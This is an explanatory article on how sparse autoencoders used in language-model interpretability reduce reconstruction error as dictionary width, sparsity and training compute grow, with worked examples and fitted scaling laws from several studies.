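# Scaling laws for sparse autoencoder width, reconstruction error and downstream usefulness

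## What are a dictionary's width, sparsity and reconstruction error?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that approximates the internal activity of a larger one, the subject model, as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long learned list. This list is called a dictionary, and its length is the dictionary's width. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, use SAEs because dictionary entries are often easier to understand than the subject model's own components. Wider dictionaries reproduce the subject model's activity more accurately, and a short formula called a scaling law can describe how the error falls as width increases. However, a more accurate dictionary may not be more useful.

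### Activations, neurons and features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it computes a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for every token. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, this vector has 768 entries. Most of the dictionaries discussed below take as input the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Others take the output of one sublayer, such as the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately.

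One entry of such a vector is called a neuron, and there is rarely a simple answer to what makes it large. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

The leading explanation, called superposition, is that the network represents more properties of its input than it has neurons. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with d. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were common, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When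 each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with strength 1 produces a reading of about 0.31 along its neighbour's direction even if the neighbour is absent. The network still works despite this interference because rare features seldom occur together and a nonlinear step can remove small readings.

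Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that perpendicular feature directions also produce polysemantic neurons if the directions are rotated away from the neuron axes. Bricken and colleagues give another example, in which one on-off neuron must help predict the next token and the input always has exactly one of four equally likely features, each with its own correct next token. The prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favours firing for two. No later analysis of that neuron's output can distinguish the two features.

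SAEs rest on the hope that not all cases are of the last kind, and that an activation vector is roughly a sum of a few meaningful directions, each scaled by how strongly its property is present. In the usual vocabulary, a *feature* is a property that the subject model itself represents, and a *latent* is one learned unit of the dictionary, with a direction and an activation value. Because a latent may or may not match a feature, *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind Google DeepMind's open collection of dictionaries for its Gemma 2 models, adopted the term "latent".

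### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE has two layers. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a vector z of latent activations, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation x̂ of the original:

z = σ(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

Here x has d entries and z has n. The width is n, which is usually much larger than d. Each row of the matrix E determines what one latent responds to, and the matching column of D is the direction that latent adds to the reconstruction. The vectors b and c are learned offsets. The activation function σ sets most entries of z to zero. The sparsity is the number of nonzero entries on a token, written k if the design fixes it and L0 if it is averaged over tokens.

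The nonlinear σ can make reconstruction much more accurate. Shi and colleagues analyze two features stored in a single dimension. As the features become rarer, a decoder with a ReLU (a function that replaces negative numbers with zero) recovers both almost perfectly, while the best linear decoder leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained.

The researcher chooses a dictionary's width. Bricken and colleagues tried widths from 512 to 131,072 on a layer of 512 neurons, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) went up to 16 million on OpenAI's GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Width is not a count of features. Gemma Scope contains more than 30 million latents in total, but Lieberum and colleagues expect many of them to overlap.

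Training adjusts E, D and the offsets to minimise a loss, averaged over billions of tokens:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·S(z)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second term, which some designs drop, penalizes dense codes, and λ sets its weight. Neither term measures interpretability and the training data have no labels, so any interpretability in the latents is a by-product of sparse reconstruction.

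Activations differ in scale from model to model, so raw squared errors are hard to compare. The standard remedy is to divide the squared error by that of a baseline that always predicts the mean activation. The result, called normalised mean squared error or the fraction of variance unexplained, is 0 for a perfect copy and 1 for a dictionary that does no better than the baseline. From here on, "reconstruction error" means this normalised error. Comparisons between studies still need care because Gao and colleagues rescale every activation vector to the same length before they compute errors, whereas Lieberum and colleagues train on activations divided by one constant for the whole dataset.

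### A worked example

Suppose a dataset has three tokens with activations (4, 1), (−1, 3) and (−3, −4). Their mean is (0, 0), so always predicting the mean gives a total squared error of 17 + 10 + 25 = 52. The dictionary has three latents with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder uses the same directions, the offsets are zero, and only the largest latent stays nonzero on each token (k = 1).

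| Activation | Encoder outputs | Kept | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | 4, 1, −3.2 | first, at 4 | (4, 0) | 1 |
| (−1, 3) | −1, 3, −1.8 | second, at 3 | (0, 3) | 1 |
| (−3, −4) | −3, −4, 5 | third, at 5 | (−3, −4) | 0 |

The total error is 2, and the reconstruction error is 2/52, or about 0.04. If we delete the third latent, the two remaining encoder outputs for the last token are negative, so a ReLU sets them to zero and the reconstruction is (0, 0). The total error rises to 27, or 0.52 after normalisation. Going from two latents to three at the same sparsity removed more than nine tenths of the error.

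More active latents lower the error too. With all three latents and k = 2, the first token keeps both its 4 and its 1, so the total error drops to 1 and the normalised error to 0.02. Comparing widths therefore means little unless the sparsity matches. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), three dictionaries of width 131,072 on the MLP of a one-layer model had errors of 0.13, 0.07 and 0.03, with about 20, 39 and 100 active latents per token. The error also depends on the place in the network. On the residual stream of a four-layer model, a dictionary of the same width with 33 active latents had an error of 0.16.

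Finally, suppose we add a fourth latent with direction (0, −1) and go back to k = 1. Its outputs on the three tokens are −1, −3 and 4. It never activates, because even the 4 is below the third latent's 5, so the width rises to four but the error doesn't change. A latent that never activates is called dead. On real data, a latent usually counts as dead if it hasn't activated for 10 million tokens. Dead latents tend to stay dead because they get no training signal from the reconstruction. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died when they took no countermeasures. When they initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents on the error left by the active ones, 7% were dead at 16 million latents.

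### Enforcing sparsity

Bricken and colleagues used the original method, which combines a ReLU with an L1 penalty, so S(z) is the sum of the latent activations. The penalty pushes small activations to zero, but it also shrinks large ones. If a latent's correct value is 4 and λ = 1, the loss (4 − z)² + z is lowest at z = 3.5, so the SAE underestimates the latent whenever it is active.

Gao and colleagues use TopK, which drops the penalty. The encoder keeps the k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero, as in the worked example. This avoids the shrinkage and lets the researcher set the sparsity directly. But every token gets the same k, regardless of how much there is to represent. A variant, BatchTopK, fixes only the average number of outputs kept per token across a batch.

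*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced JumpReLU SAEs, in which each latent has its own learned threshold. Outputs below the threshold become zero, and outputs above it pass through unchanged. S(z) counts the active latents. Because this count does not change when a threshold moves slightly, it provides no useful gradient for ordinary training, so the method uses a smoothed estimate of the gradient instead.

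Matryoshka training changes what the dictionary must reconstruct, and researchers can combine it with these activation functions. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, order the latents and define nested groups consisting of the first m₁ latents, the first m₂, and so on up to the full width. Each group must reconstruct the activation using only its own latents, and the loss sums the errors of all the groups, so the early latents have to cover general properties. In an ordinary wide dictionary, sparsity pressure tends to split a general latent into specific ones (feature splitting) or to stop it from activating in cases where a specific latent has taken over (feature absorption).

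The extra constraint reduces reconstruction accuracy, by about two percentage points of explained variance in one comparison on Gemma 2 2B. Google DeepMind accepted such a reduction in its next release, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which contains JumpReLU dictionaries of 16,000 to a million latents trained on the Gemma 3 models. These dictionaries were trained with a Matryoshka loss and a penalty that pulls the number of active latents towards a chosen target.

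### Power laws, exponents and floors

A power law relates error to width n by error = A·n^(−α), where A is a constant and α is the exponent. Taking logarithms gives log(error) = log A − α·log n, which is a straight line with slope −α when plotted on logarithmic axes. This is why scaling plots use them. A tenfold increase in width multiplies the error by 10^(−α), whatever the starting width.

Whether widening the dictionary is worth the money depends on the exponent α. With α = 0.3, using ten times as many latents halves the error. With α = 0.1, it reduces the error by only a fifth, and halving the error takes about a thousand times as many latents.

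Many fits add a constant F, giving error = A·n^(−α) + F. F is the floor, the error that remains at a given sparsity however wide the dictionary is, and the rest is the reducible error. Gao and colleagues had not expected SAEs to need a floor, but including one substantially improved their fits. The table shows three invented dictionaries that all start with an error of 0.40.

| Width, relative to the start | α = 0.1, no floor | α = 0.3, no floor | α = 0.3, floor of 0.10 |
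|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

The reducible error in the last column halves with each tenfold increase in width, beginning with the drop from 0.30 to 0.15. The total error falls by a smaller factor each time, so its line flattens on logarithmic axes. Its slope is about −0.20 over the first tenfold step, −0.15 over the second and −0.10 over the third. A fit to only the two widest dictionaries that assumed no floor would therefore give an exponent of 0.1, while the exponent of the reducible error is 0.3. Comparing exponents from different studies requires knowing whether each fit included a floor and which widths it covered.

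### What people want from latents

Researchers train dictionaries for uses beyond reconstructing activations accurately. Bricken and colleagues wanted to monitor a network for a particular feature, change its behaviour predictably, and show which properties of the input it was using. Downstream metrics are proxies for such uses, and most are of three kinds.

*Probing* tests detection with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text, such as its language, from activations or latents. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a widely used suite of SAE tests, includes a sparse version in which the probe uses only the few latents whose average activation differs most between examples with and without the property. High accuracy from a single latent suggests that the latent corresponds to the property.

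In *steering*, the experimenter tests control by adding a direction to the activations, or setting a latent to a new value, and observing how the output changes. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, gives a careful form of this edit. The edit replaces the activation x with x + D(z′ − z), where D is the decoder, z is the original set of latent activations and z′ is the altered set. Only the difference passes through the decoder, so whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct stays in place. High reconstruction error therefore does not directly harm the edit, and a wider dictionary can improve it only by offering better directions or latents that activate at better times.

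*Automated interpretability scoring* tests how well a latent can be explained. A language model reads passages that activate the latent and writes a description of it. A model then uses the description to predict which passages in another set activate the latent, and the score is the accuracy of those predictions.

All three take more work to compute than squared error, and they are noisier. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tracked four deliberately different dictionaries through training and found no downstream metric that distinguished them as clearly and steadily as mean squared error. The underlying problem is that nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check against. Researchers came to optimise reconstruction error because it is precise and easy to compute.

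A dictionary can also reach zero reconstruction error without learning any interpretable structure. Gao and colleagues describe the limiting case, an infinitely wide dictionary with k = 1, which has a separate latent for every possible activation vector and so reconstructs each one perfectly. Real dictionaries are far from that limit. It is still an open question whether lowering the error as widths grow from thousands to millions yields latents that detect, explain or control more, and if so, up to what width. In an early set of scaling results published in April 2024, Anthropic researchers called the training loss a useful proxy but warned that its link to useful latents might break down at sufficient scale.

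## How does reconstruction error fall as latents are added?

The most complete measurement is still OpenAI's from 2024. Gao and colleagues trained TopK dictionaries of many widths and sparsities and fitted one formula to the dictionaries' reconstruction errors. Later work on Google DeepMind's dictionaries and on text embeddings supports the formula's general shape but tests it less strictly.

### OpenAI's experiment

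The activations came from GPT-2 small and from a series of models of increasing size, up to GPT-4, that share GPT-4's architecture and training setup. The researchers trained each dictionary on the residual stream at a single layer, three quarters of the way through GPT-2 small and five sixths of the way through the GPT-4-series models. They wanted a layer late enough to contain many features but not so late that it had specialised in predicting the next token. They used contexts of 64 tokens.

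Because TopK fixes k, width can vary while sparsity stays put. Training length is harder to hold equal. For this fit Gao and colleagues trained each dictionary to convergence, meaning until its error stopped falling, whatever the compute spent. The result is an estimate of the lowest error their method can reach at each width. (They also fitted the lowest error for a fixed amount of compute, which is a different curve and the subject of the next section.)

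Wider dictionaries need more tokens to converge. The number needed grew roughly as n^0.6 on GPT-2 small and n^0.65 on GPT-4, so on GPT-4's trend a dictionary 128 times as wide needs about 23 times as many tokens. The largest learning rate that still converged shrank in proportion to 1/√n. The token trend cannot continue indefinitely, because each latent is active on an average of k/n of tokens and so gets fewer examples to learn from if tokens grow more slowly than width. After a 128-fold widening on GPT-4's trend, each latent would get less than a fifth as many examples.

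### The joint law

The formula for GPT-4 activations gives the reconstruction error L as a function of width n and sparsity k:

L(n, k) = exp(a + b_k ln k + b_n ln n + g ln k ln n) + exp(z + h ln k)

The fitted constants are a = −0.50, b_k = 0.26, b_n = −0.017, g = −0.042, z = −1.32 and h = −0.085.

The first exponential is the reducible error. For any fixed k it is an ordinary power law, A·n^(−α), with

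A = exp(a + b_k ln k)

α = −(b_n + g ln k)

The constants a and b_k set the size of the reducible error, while b_n and g set the width exponent. Nearly all of that exponent comes from g, the interaction between width and sparsity, because b_n, the part that doesn't depend on sparsity, is tiny. The second exponential is the error floor, which doesn't depend on n. Its level depends on z, and h makes it fall slowly as k grows.

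More active latents improve reconstruction in any dictionary with more than about 490 latents, which includes every dictionary of practical interest. The positive b_k taken alone would mean that more active latents make reconstruction worse, but the interaction term outweighs it at these sizes.

Now take k = 32, whose natural logarithm is 3.466. The width exponent is 0.017 + 0.042 × 3.466, or about 0.16. The constant A is exp(−0.50 + 0.26 × 3.466), or about 1.49. The floor is exp(−1.32 − 0.085 × 3.466), or about 0.20. For a dictionary of 131,072 latents, the reducible part is 1.49 × 131,072^(−0.163), which is 0.22, and the predicted total is 0.42. The same arithmetic gives the other rows:

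| Width at k = 32 | Reducible error | Floor | Predicted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| 131,072 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 16,777,216 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Each doubling of width removes about 11% of the reducible error, so halving that error takes about 70 times as many latents. Total error falls more slowly because it includes a floor that doesn't change with width. Doubling a dictionary of 131,072 latents lowers the predicted total by about 6%, and doubling one of 16 million, where the floor is two thirds of the remaining error, lowers it by less than 4%.

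Some of the remaining gain is not evidence of a better dictionary. Gao and colleagues point out that a wider dictionary is a looser information bottleneck. Specifying which 32 latents are active takes about 426 bits with 131,072 latents and about 650 bits with 16.8 million. The choice of latents in the wider dictionary therefore carries about 50% more information, which should make reconstruction more accurate whether or not the latents match features of the subject model.

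### How far the fit can be trusted

Gao and colleagues plot the joint fit for widths of roughly 10,000 to 100,000 latents and for k from 32 to 512. The first two rows of the table are therefore in or near the measured range. The last two are extrapolations, and the final row extrapolates by a factor of more than a hundred.

The team trained the study's best-known dictionary, which has 16 million latents, on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations, but ran out of compute before it converged. They show its best checkpoint beside the fitted curve and leave it out of the consistent series. The predicted error of 0.30 at that width is therefore untested, and so is the claim that the floor stays at 0.20.

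Small errors in the exponent also greatly change the estimated number of latents. Halving the reducible error would take about 70 times as many latents with an exponent of 0.163, 47 times as many with 0.18, and about 100 times as many with 0.15. The paper describes its separate fits of error, learning rate and token budget as noisy, especially for GPT-4, because they used only a coarse grid of learning rates and the number of tokens needed depends on the learning rate. The estimate of about 70 times is therefore best read as a range from several dozen to a hundred.

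### Sparsity changes the exponent

Because g is negative, the curve gets steeper as more latents are allowed to be active. These are the values the formula gives across the plotted range of k:

| k | Width exponent | Floor | Widening that halves the reducible error | Predicted error at 131,072 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 71 times | 0.42 |
| 64 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 37 times | 0.37 |
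| 128 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 23 times | 0.34 |
| 256 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 16 times | 0.30 |
| 512 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 12 times | 0.27 |

A dictionary of 131,072 latents with k = 256 has the same predicted error as one of 16 million with k = 32. If low error were the only aim, activating eight times as many latents would be far more efficient than widening the dictionary 128 times. But someone explaining a token's activation must then account for 256 latents instead of 32. A width exponent for SAEs is incomplete without the sparsity at which it holds.

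The law breaks down when k gets close to the number of entries in the activation vector. Reconstruction is then trivial, because a dictionary can learn the k directions along which activations vary most and keep nearly all of them switched on. This is close to principal component analysis, a standard way of compressing data that involves no sparsity. In GPT-2 small, whose activation vectors have 768 entries, dictionaries began to contain many densely active latents at around k = 256. The effect was strong at k = 512, where the trends between k and error bent and the error became much less sensitive to width.

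### The training method changes it too

At 128 active latents, error fell more steeply with width for TopK dictionaries than for dictionaries trained with a ReLU and an L1 penalty. The gap widened with scale even though Gao and colleagues tried several learning rates and penalty strengths for the ReLU dictionaries. The comparison needed some interpolation because the L1 penalty does not set the number of active latents exactly.

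The L1 penalty shrinks activations, which explains part of this gap. To measure how much, the researchers kept each dictionary's selection of active latents fixed and solved for the activation values that minimised the error. This raised activations in the ReLU dictionaries and improved their reconstructions, but closed only part of the gap to TopK. The rest came from worse learned directions or a worse selection of active latents. A fitted exponent therefore depends on both the subject model and the training recipe. A better recipe could steepen the curve, and perhaps lower its floor, even if the subject model's activations stayed the same.

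### Larger subject models are harder to reconstruct

Gao and colleagues also held k at 32 and varied the subject model, using members of the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned about six orders of magnitude. Larger subject models needed wider dictionaries to reach the same error. Their width exponents were also worse, meaning that each added latent removed a smaller share of the error.

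The exponent was about 0.26 for GPT-2 small, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4 at k = 32. At those rates, halving the reducible error takes about 14 times as many latents on GPT-2 small and 70 times as many on GPT-4. The two models differ in more than size, so this comparison only roughly illustrates the effect of size and doesn't measure it.

It isn't clear how much of the effect comes from larger models having more features and how much from holding k fixed. A larger model may represent more properties of each token, and 32 latents would then cover a smaller share of them. Since the exponent rises with k, increasing k with the size of the subject model might recover some of the loss. Either way, a width that works well on a small model is a poor guide to the width a frontier model needs.

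### Google DeepMind's width series

Gemma Scope is the obvious public check on OpenAI's fit, which relies largely on a proprietary model. Lieberum and colleagues released JumpReLU dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, at every power of two from 16,384 to about 1 million latents. The six widths up to 524,288 form a matched series because they share one set of sparsity penalties. The million-latent dictionaries are not part of this series because their penalties covered a different range.

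Gemma Scope finds that wider dictionaries reconstruct better at a given sparsity. It plots error against the number of active latents, but gives no table by width and no fitted exponent. Its comparison across the full range of widths uses a downstream measure, which is how much the language model's predictions worsen when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. Gemma Scope therefore confirms the direction of OpenAI's result but does not quantify the effect of width on reconstruction error.

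Its training budgets also make it a weaker test:

| Width | Training tokens |
|---|---|
| 16,384 | 4 billion |
| 32,768 to 524,288 | 8 billion |
| about 1 million | 16 billion |

Between 32,768 and 524,288 latents, the width grows 16-fold while the training budget stays at 8 billion tokens. On OpenAI's trends, the widest dictionary in this range would need five to six times as many tokens to converge as the narrowest. Across the whole series, the tokens needed would grow 12- to 15-fold, but the budget only quadruples. Unless 8 billion tokens were already ample for the wider dictionaries, training left them further from their best possible error than the narrow ones, and a curve through the results would look flatter than the true one. The budget also doubles at the first and last steps of the series, so part of the improvement there may come from longer training. The middle of the curve is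 probably too flat, but the size of this bias is uncertain because OpenAI's trends come from TopK dictionaries on other models.

Two smaller differences affect the comparison. Autoencoders of different widths can have different numbers of active latents even when they share a sparsity penalty, so anyone fitting a law must first interpolate to a common sparsity. Lieberum and colleagues also measured errors on sequences of 1,024 tokens, compared with OpenAI's 64. Reconstruction is nearly perfect on the first few tokens of a sequence and then gets worse, and on the residual stream the error keeps rising before gradually leveling off. Short contexts should therefore give lower average errors even with the same dictionary.

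### A 2026 refit on the same dictionaries

In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted OpenAI's law to these dictionaries separately at every layer. They used 844 residual-stream dictionaries covering all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and all 42 of Gemma 2 9B, and interpolated each layer's errors across sparsity.

Most layers have only two widths in common, which are 16,384 and 65,536 latents on the smaller model and 16,384 and 131,072 on the larger. A straight line on logarithmic axes can always be drawn through two points, so two widths are too few to show whether the curve bends or to determine the constants of the six-constant law. Zaher and colleagues instead fitted the four constants of the first exponential and assumed a floor of zero, adding a floor only at the six layers with three or more widths. They note that assuming a zero floor makes the fitted exponent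 too low if the true floor is above zero. They also divide each squared error by the squared length of the activation vector, not by the error of predicting the mean, so their error levels are not directly comparable with OpenAI's.

The refit shows that the width exponent varies from layer to layer within a model. The shape of the activations partly predicts this variation, as a later section explains. The refit is weaker evidence for the power law itself, because most layers had too few widths to test it.

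### A better grid in Gemma Scope 2

The second release comes closer to the ideal design for this question. McDougall and colleagues trained residual-stream dictionaries at four depths in each of five Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The dictionaries have about 16,000, 64,000, 256,000 or 1 million latents. At each width, they aimed for 10, 50 and 150 active latents, which should make sparsities match more closely across widths than in the first release.

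On Gemma 3 1B, dictionaries that were wider or had more active latents had lower reconstruction error. The paper plots this trade-off but does not fit an exponent for width.

The grid would still support a stricter test than the first release did. Four widths at each of three sparsities are barely enough to estimate an error floor, and the hundredfold range in subject model size would allow a public check of the finding that larger models have worse exponents. However, Matryoshka training reduces accuracy somewhat, and if the reduction changes with width, the exponent will differ from that of a plain dictionary trained on the same activations.

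### The same pattern in text embeddings

O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) provide an independent replication on a different kind of vector, the text embedding, which is a single list of numbers that summarises a whole passage. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, they trained TopK dictionaries on OpenAI embeddings of about 272,000 astrophysics abstracts and 153,000 computer science abstracts. Each embedding has 1,536 entries. They varied k from 16 to 128 and the width from two to nine times the embedding length, or about 3,000 to 14,000 latents.

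For each k, reconstruction error fell as a power of width, with exponents from 0.12 to 0.18. The exponent rose with k, as it did for GPT-4, and was slightly higher for the computer science abstracts.

These exponents are close to OpenAI's 0.16 but not directly comparable with it. O'Neill and colleagues fitted their law without a floor, so their exponents describe how the total error falls, whereas OpenAI's describes only the reducible part. Extending OpenAI's law to the same widths gives a slope for the total error of about 0.09 at k = 16 and 0.14 at k = 128. By this measure, adding latents reduces error somewhat faster for the embeddings than for GPT-4's activations, although these widths are below the range used to fit OpenAI's law.

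The replication covers less than a fivefold range of widths, so it is hard to tell whether the power law has a floor. All the dictionaries trained for about 13,200 steps rather than to a convergence criterion. The replication does show that the pattern, including the steepening with k, does not depend on GPT-4 or on token-by-token activations.

### Why a power law?

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) offers an explanation, based on how often features occur, for why an SAE's error can follow a power law. The definition of an SAE does not require this. The paper treats training as an allocation problem in which the dictionary's N latents are divided among the subject model's features in whatever way lowers the total loss most. To simplify the mathematics, it assumes that each latent serves one feature and that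 different features occupy perpendicular directions.

Suppose first that every feature is either present or absent, always with the same strength. One latent captures such a feature completely and a second adds nothing, so the best dictionary of N latents gives one to each of the N most common features. The remaining error comes from all the rarer features. If the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), the frequencies of all features beyond the N-th sum to a total proportional to N^(−α), so the error falls as a power law in width.

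On this account, a low exponent means a long tail of rare features. With an exponent of 0.16, feature frequencies would fall as i^(−1.16), so the ten-thousandth feature would be about 14 times rarer than the thousandth. Doubling the dictionary would then remove only 11% of the remaining error. But this simple model does not explain why the exponent rises with k, since feature frequencies should depend on the subject model and its text, not on how many latents the dictionary may use.

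Reconstruction error can fall more slowly if some features are continuous, such as a position on a circle, which no single direction can represent. Michaud and colleagues trained small ReLU dictionaries on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling slowly as dozens of latents divided the circle into ever shorter arcs. Suppose the loss on one such feature falls as m^(−β) when it has m latents. If β is larger than α, the total loss still falls as N^(−α) and the number of features found grows in proportion to width. If β is smaller, the total loss falls as N^(−β), and an increasing share of latents goes to subdividing common features while rarer ones go unrepresented. In a simulation with one continuous feature that was common and slow to saturate, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

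Both cases produce a straight line on logarithmic axes, so we cannot tell from a clean scaling law which one a real dictionary is in. Michaud and colleagues leave the question open because nobody knows the true frequencies of features or the shapes of the continuous ones. Their one reassuring result comes from artificial data, where dictionaries stopped subdividing early when points varied in distance from the centre as well as in angle. If features inside language models vary in strength in the same way, most added latents may still be capturing new features.

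## How does error fall with training compute?

OpenAI's joint law describes dictionaries trained until their error stopped falling. A team with a fixed compute budget must instead trade dictionary width against training time to get the lowest error. Anthropic and OpenAI both studied this tradeoff in 2024 and found that the best achievable loss falls roughly as a power of compute. OpenAI's exponent is so small that halving the reducible error takes thousands of times as much compute.

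### Why compute is width times tokens

An SAE encodes one token by multiplying an activation vector of d entries by an encoder matrix with one row for each of its n latents, which takes n × d multiplications. For GPT-2 small, where d is 768, an SAE with 131,072 latents needs about 100 million. Training adds the decoder pass and four gradient computations, each about as large as the encoder pass in a naive implementation. For a given subject model, training compute is therefore proportional to the SAE's width times the number of training tokens.

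Gao and colleagues reduced the constant by exploiting sparsity. Only k latents are active on a token, so their code skips nearly all the work in five of the six computations, for a theoretical saving of up to six times. The encoder pass stays dense, because a TopK dictionary must compute every latent's output before it can tell which are largest. Compute still grows as width times tokens. (Running the subject model to produce the activations costs extra, and a later section adds up the whole bill.)

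### The best split of a budget

Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, published constants that make the trade-off concrete. They trained BatchTopK dictionaries with an average of 32 active latents on layer 15 of Llama-3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, using four widths and three token budgets. When every training activation is fresh, their law for the reconstruction error is

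error = 0.240 + 0.328·W^(−0.486) + 0.440·T^(−0.477)

where W is the width in thousands of latents and T is the number of training tokens in millions. The second term is the penalty for having too few latents, and the third is the penalty for too little training. Every row below has the same product of width and tokens, so all five dictionaries cost about the same to train.

| Width | Training tokens | Penalty for width | Penalty for training | Predicted error |
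|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 1.28 billion | 0.085 | 0.014 | 0.340 |
| 32,000 | 640 million | 0.061 | 0.020 | 0.321 |
| 64,000 | 320 million | 0.043 | 0.028 | 0.312 |
| 128,000 | 160 million | 0.031 | 0.039 | 0.310 |
| 256,000 | 80 million | 0.022 | 0.054 | 0.317 |

The last row extrapolates beyond the measured grid. Error is lowest near 100,000 latents and 200 million tokens, between the narrowest dictionary, which has more data than it can use, and the widest, which has too little. The compute-optimal frontier is the curve that joins the minima across compute budgets. Error is quite flat around the minimum, so missing the ideal width by a factor of two raises it only slightly.

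With these constants, the best width and the best number of tokens both grow roughly as the square root of compute. With both at their best values, the reducible error falls as compute to the power −0.24.

### Anthropic's sweeps

The first study of this kind came from Anthropic in April 2024. Jack Lindsey and four colleagues trained dictionaries on the residual stream after the third layer of a four-layer transformer. They varied the width and the number of training steps and held the learning rate, batch size and other settings fixed. Their loss was the squared error plus five times the L1 penalty. They reported qualitatively similar results with other weightings and with the number of active latents in place of the L1 term.

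A month later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model. They trained three dictionaries, with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents, on the residual stream at the model's middle layer, and used the scaling analysis to choose the number of training steps for the largest. When they divided each compute budget optimally between width and training steps, the loss fell approximately as a power of compute over the range they tested. The optimal width and number of steps also followed power laws, with width growing somewhat faster, though they warned that this could change at larger budgets.

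The sweep on Sonnet used a single learning rate. The team then tuned the learning rate at several compute budgets, found that the best value fell roughly as a power of compute, and extrapolated that trend to the large runs. Lindsey and colleagues had cautioned that tuning the learning rate together with width and steps might change the trends, so the finding that width should grow faster than steps is tentative. The Llama constants imply that the two should grow at almost the same rate.

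"Scaling Monosemanticity" gives no exponents for Sonnet, and it leaves the units off some plots because the model is proprietary. Nobody outside Anthropic can therefore calculate how much ten times more training compute would have reduced the error.

OpenAI fitted reconstruction error alone, whereas Anthropic fitted a loss that adds an L1 penalty on the activations. This combined loss can fall because activations shrink, even if the squared error stays the same. Dictionaries with nearly the same loss can also use different numbers of latents to describe each token. In some of Anthropic's runs, training twice as long with half as many latents, at the same compute, changed the squared error and the L1 term by less than 1% but cut the number of active latents by 30%.

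### OpenAI's compute law

Gao and colleagues followed the same approach with TopK dictionaries, which need no sparsity penalty, and so could fit the reconstruction error directly. For GPT-4 activations they obtained

L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056·C^(−0.084)

where C is the compute spent on the dictionary as a fraction of the compute spent on pretraining GPT-4. The plotted budgets run from roughly a billionth to a hundred-thousandth of that amount.

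| C | Reducible error | Predicted error |
|---|---|---|
| 10^−9 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| 10^−7 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| 10^−5 | 0.15 | 0.24 |

Using ten times the compute removes about 18% of the reducible error, and halving that error takes 2^(1/0.084), or about 3,800, times the compute. If the law held up to C = 1, where training the dictionary takes as much compute as training GPT-4, the error would still be about 0.15. That estimate extrapolates by five orders of magnitude, and the smallest dictionaries in the study were off the trend.

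Much of the difference between the GPT-4 and Llama exponents, 0.084 and 0.24, comes from the fitted floors, which are 0.09 for GPT-4 and 0.24 for Llama. A lower floor leaves more error in the power-law term, which must then fall more slowly to match the same data. At a total error of 0.30, doubling compute lowers the error by about 4% under the GPT-4 law and about 3% under the Llama law. The two studies used different subject models, so this agreement may be partly luck, but it suggests that the fits are more reliable for predicting the effect of the next doubling than for predicting the error at the limit of very large compute.

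OpenAI's two fits give different values for that limit. The joint law has a floor between 0.16 and 0.20 for the plotted values of k, whereas the compute law levels off at 0.09. They can't both be right at those sparsities, because unlimited compute can do no better than an autoencoder of unlimited width trained to convergence.

Gao and colleagues also called the compute-optimal approach "arguably unprincipled" for autoencoders. The method comes from language-model training, where only the predictions matter, so any combination of size and data that improves them is acceptable. SAEs, however, are trained for their latents, and choosing the width by error alone favours wide dictionaries, which have a looser information bottleneck, whether or not their latents are better.

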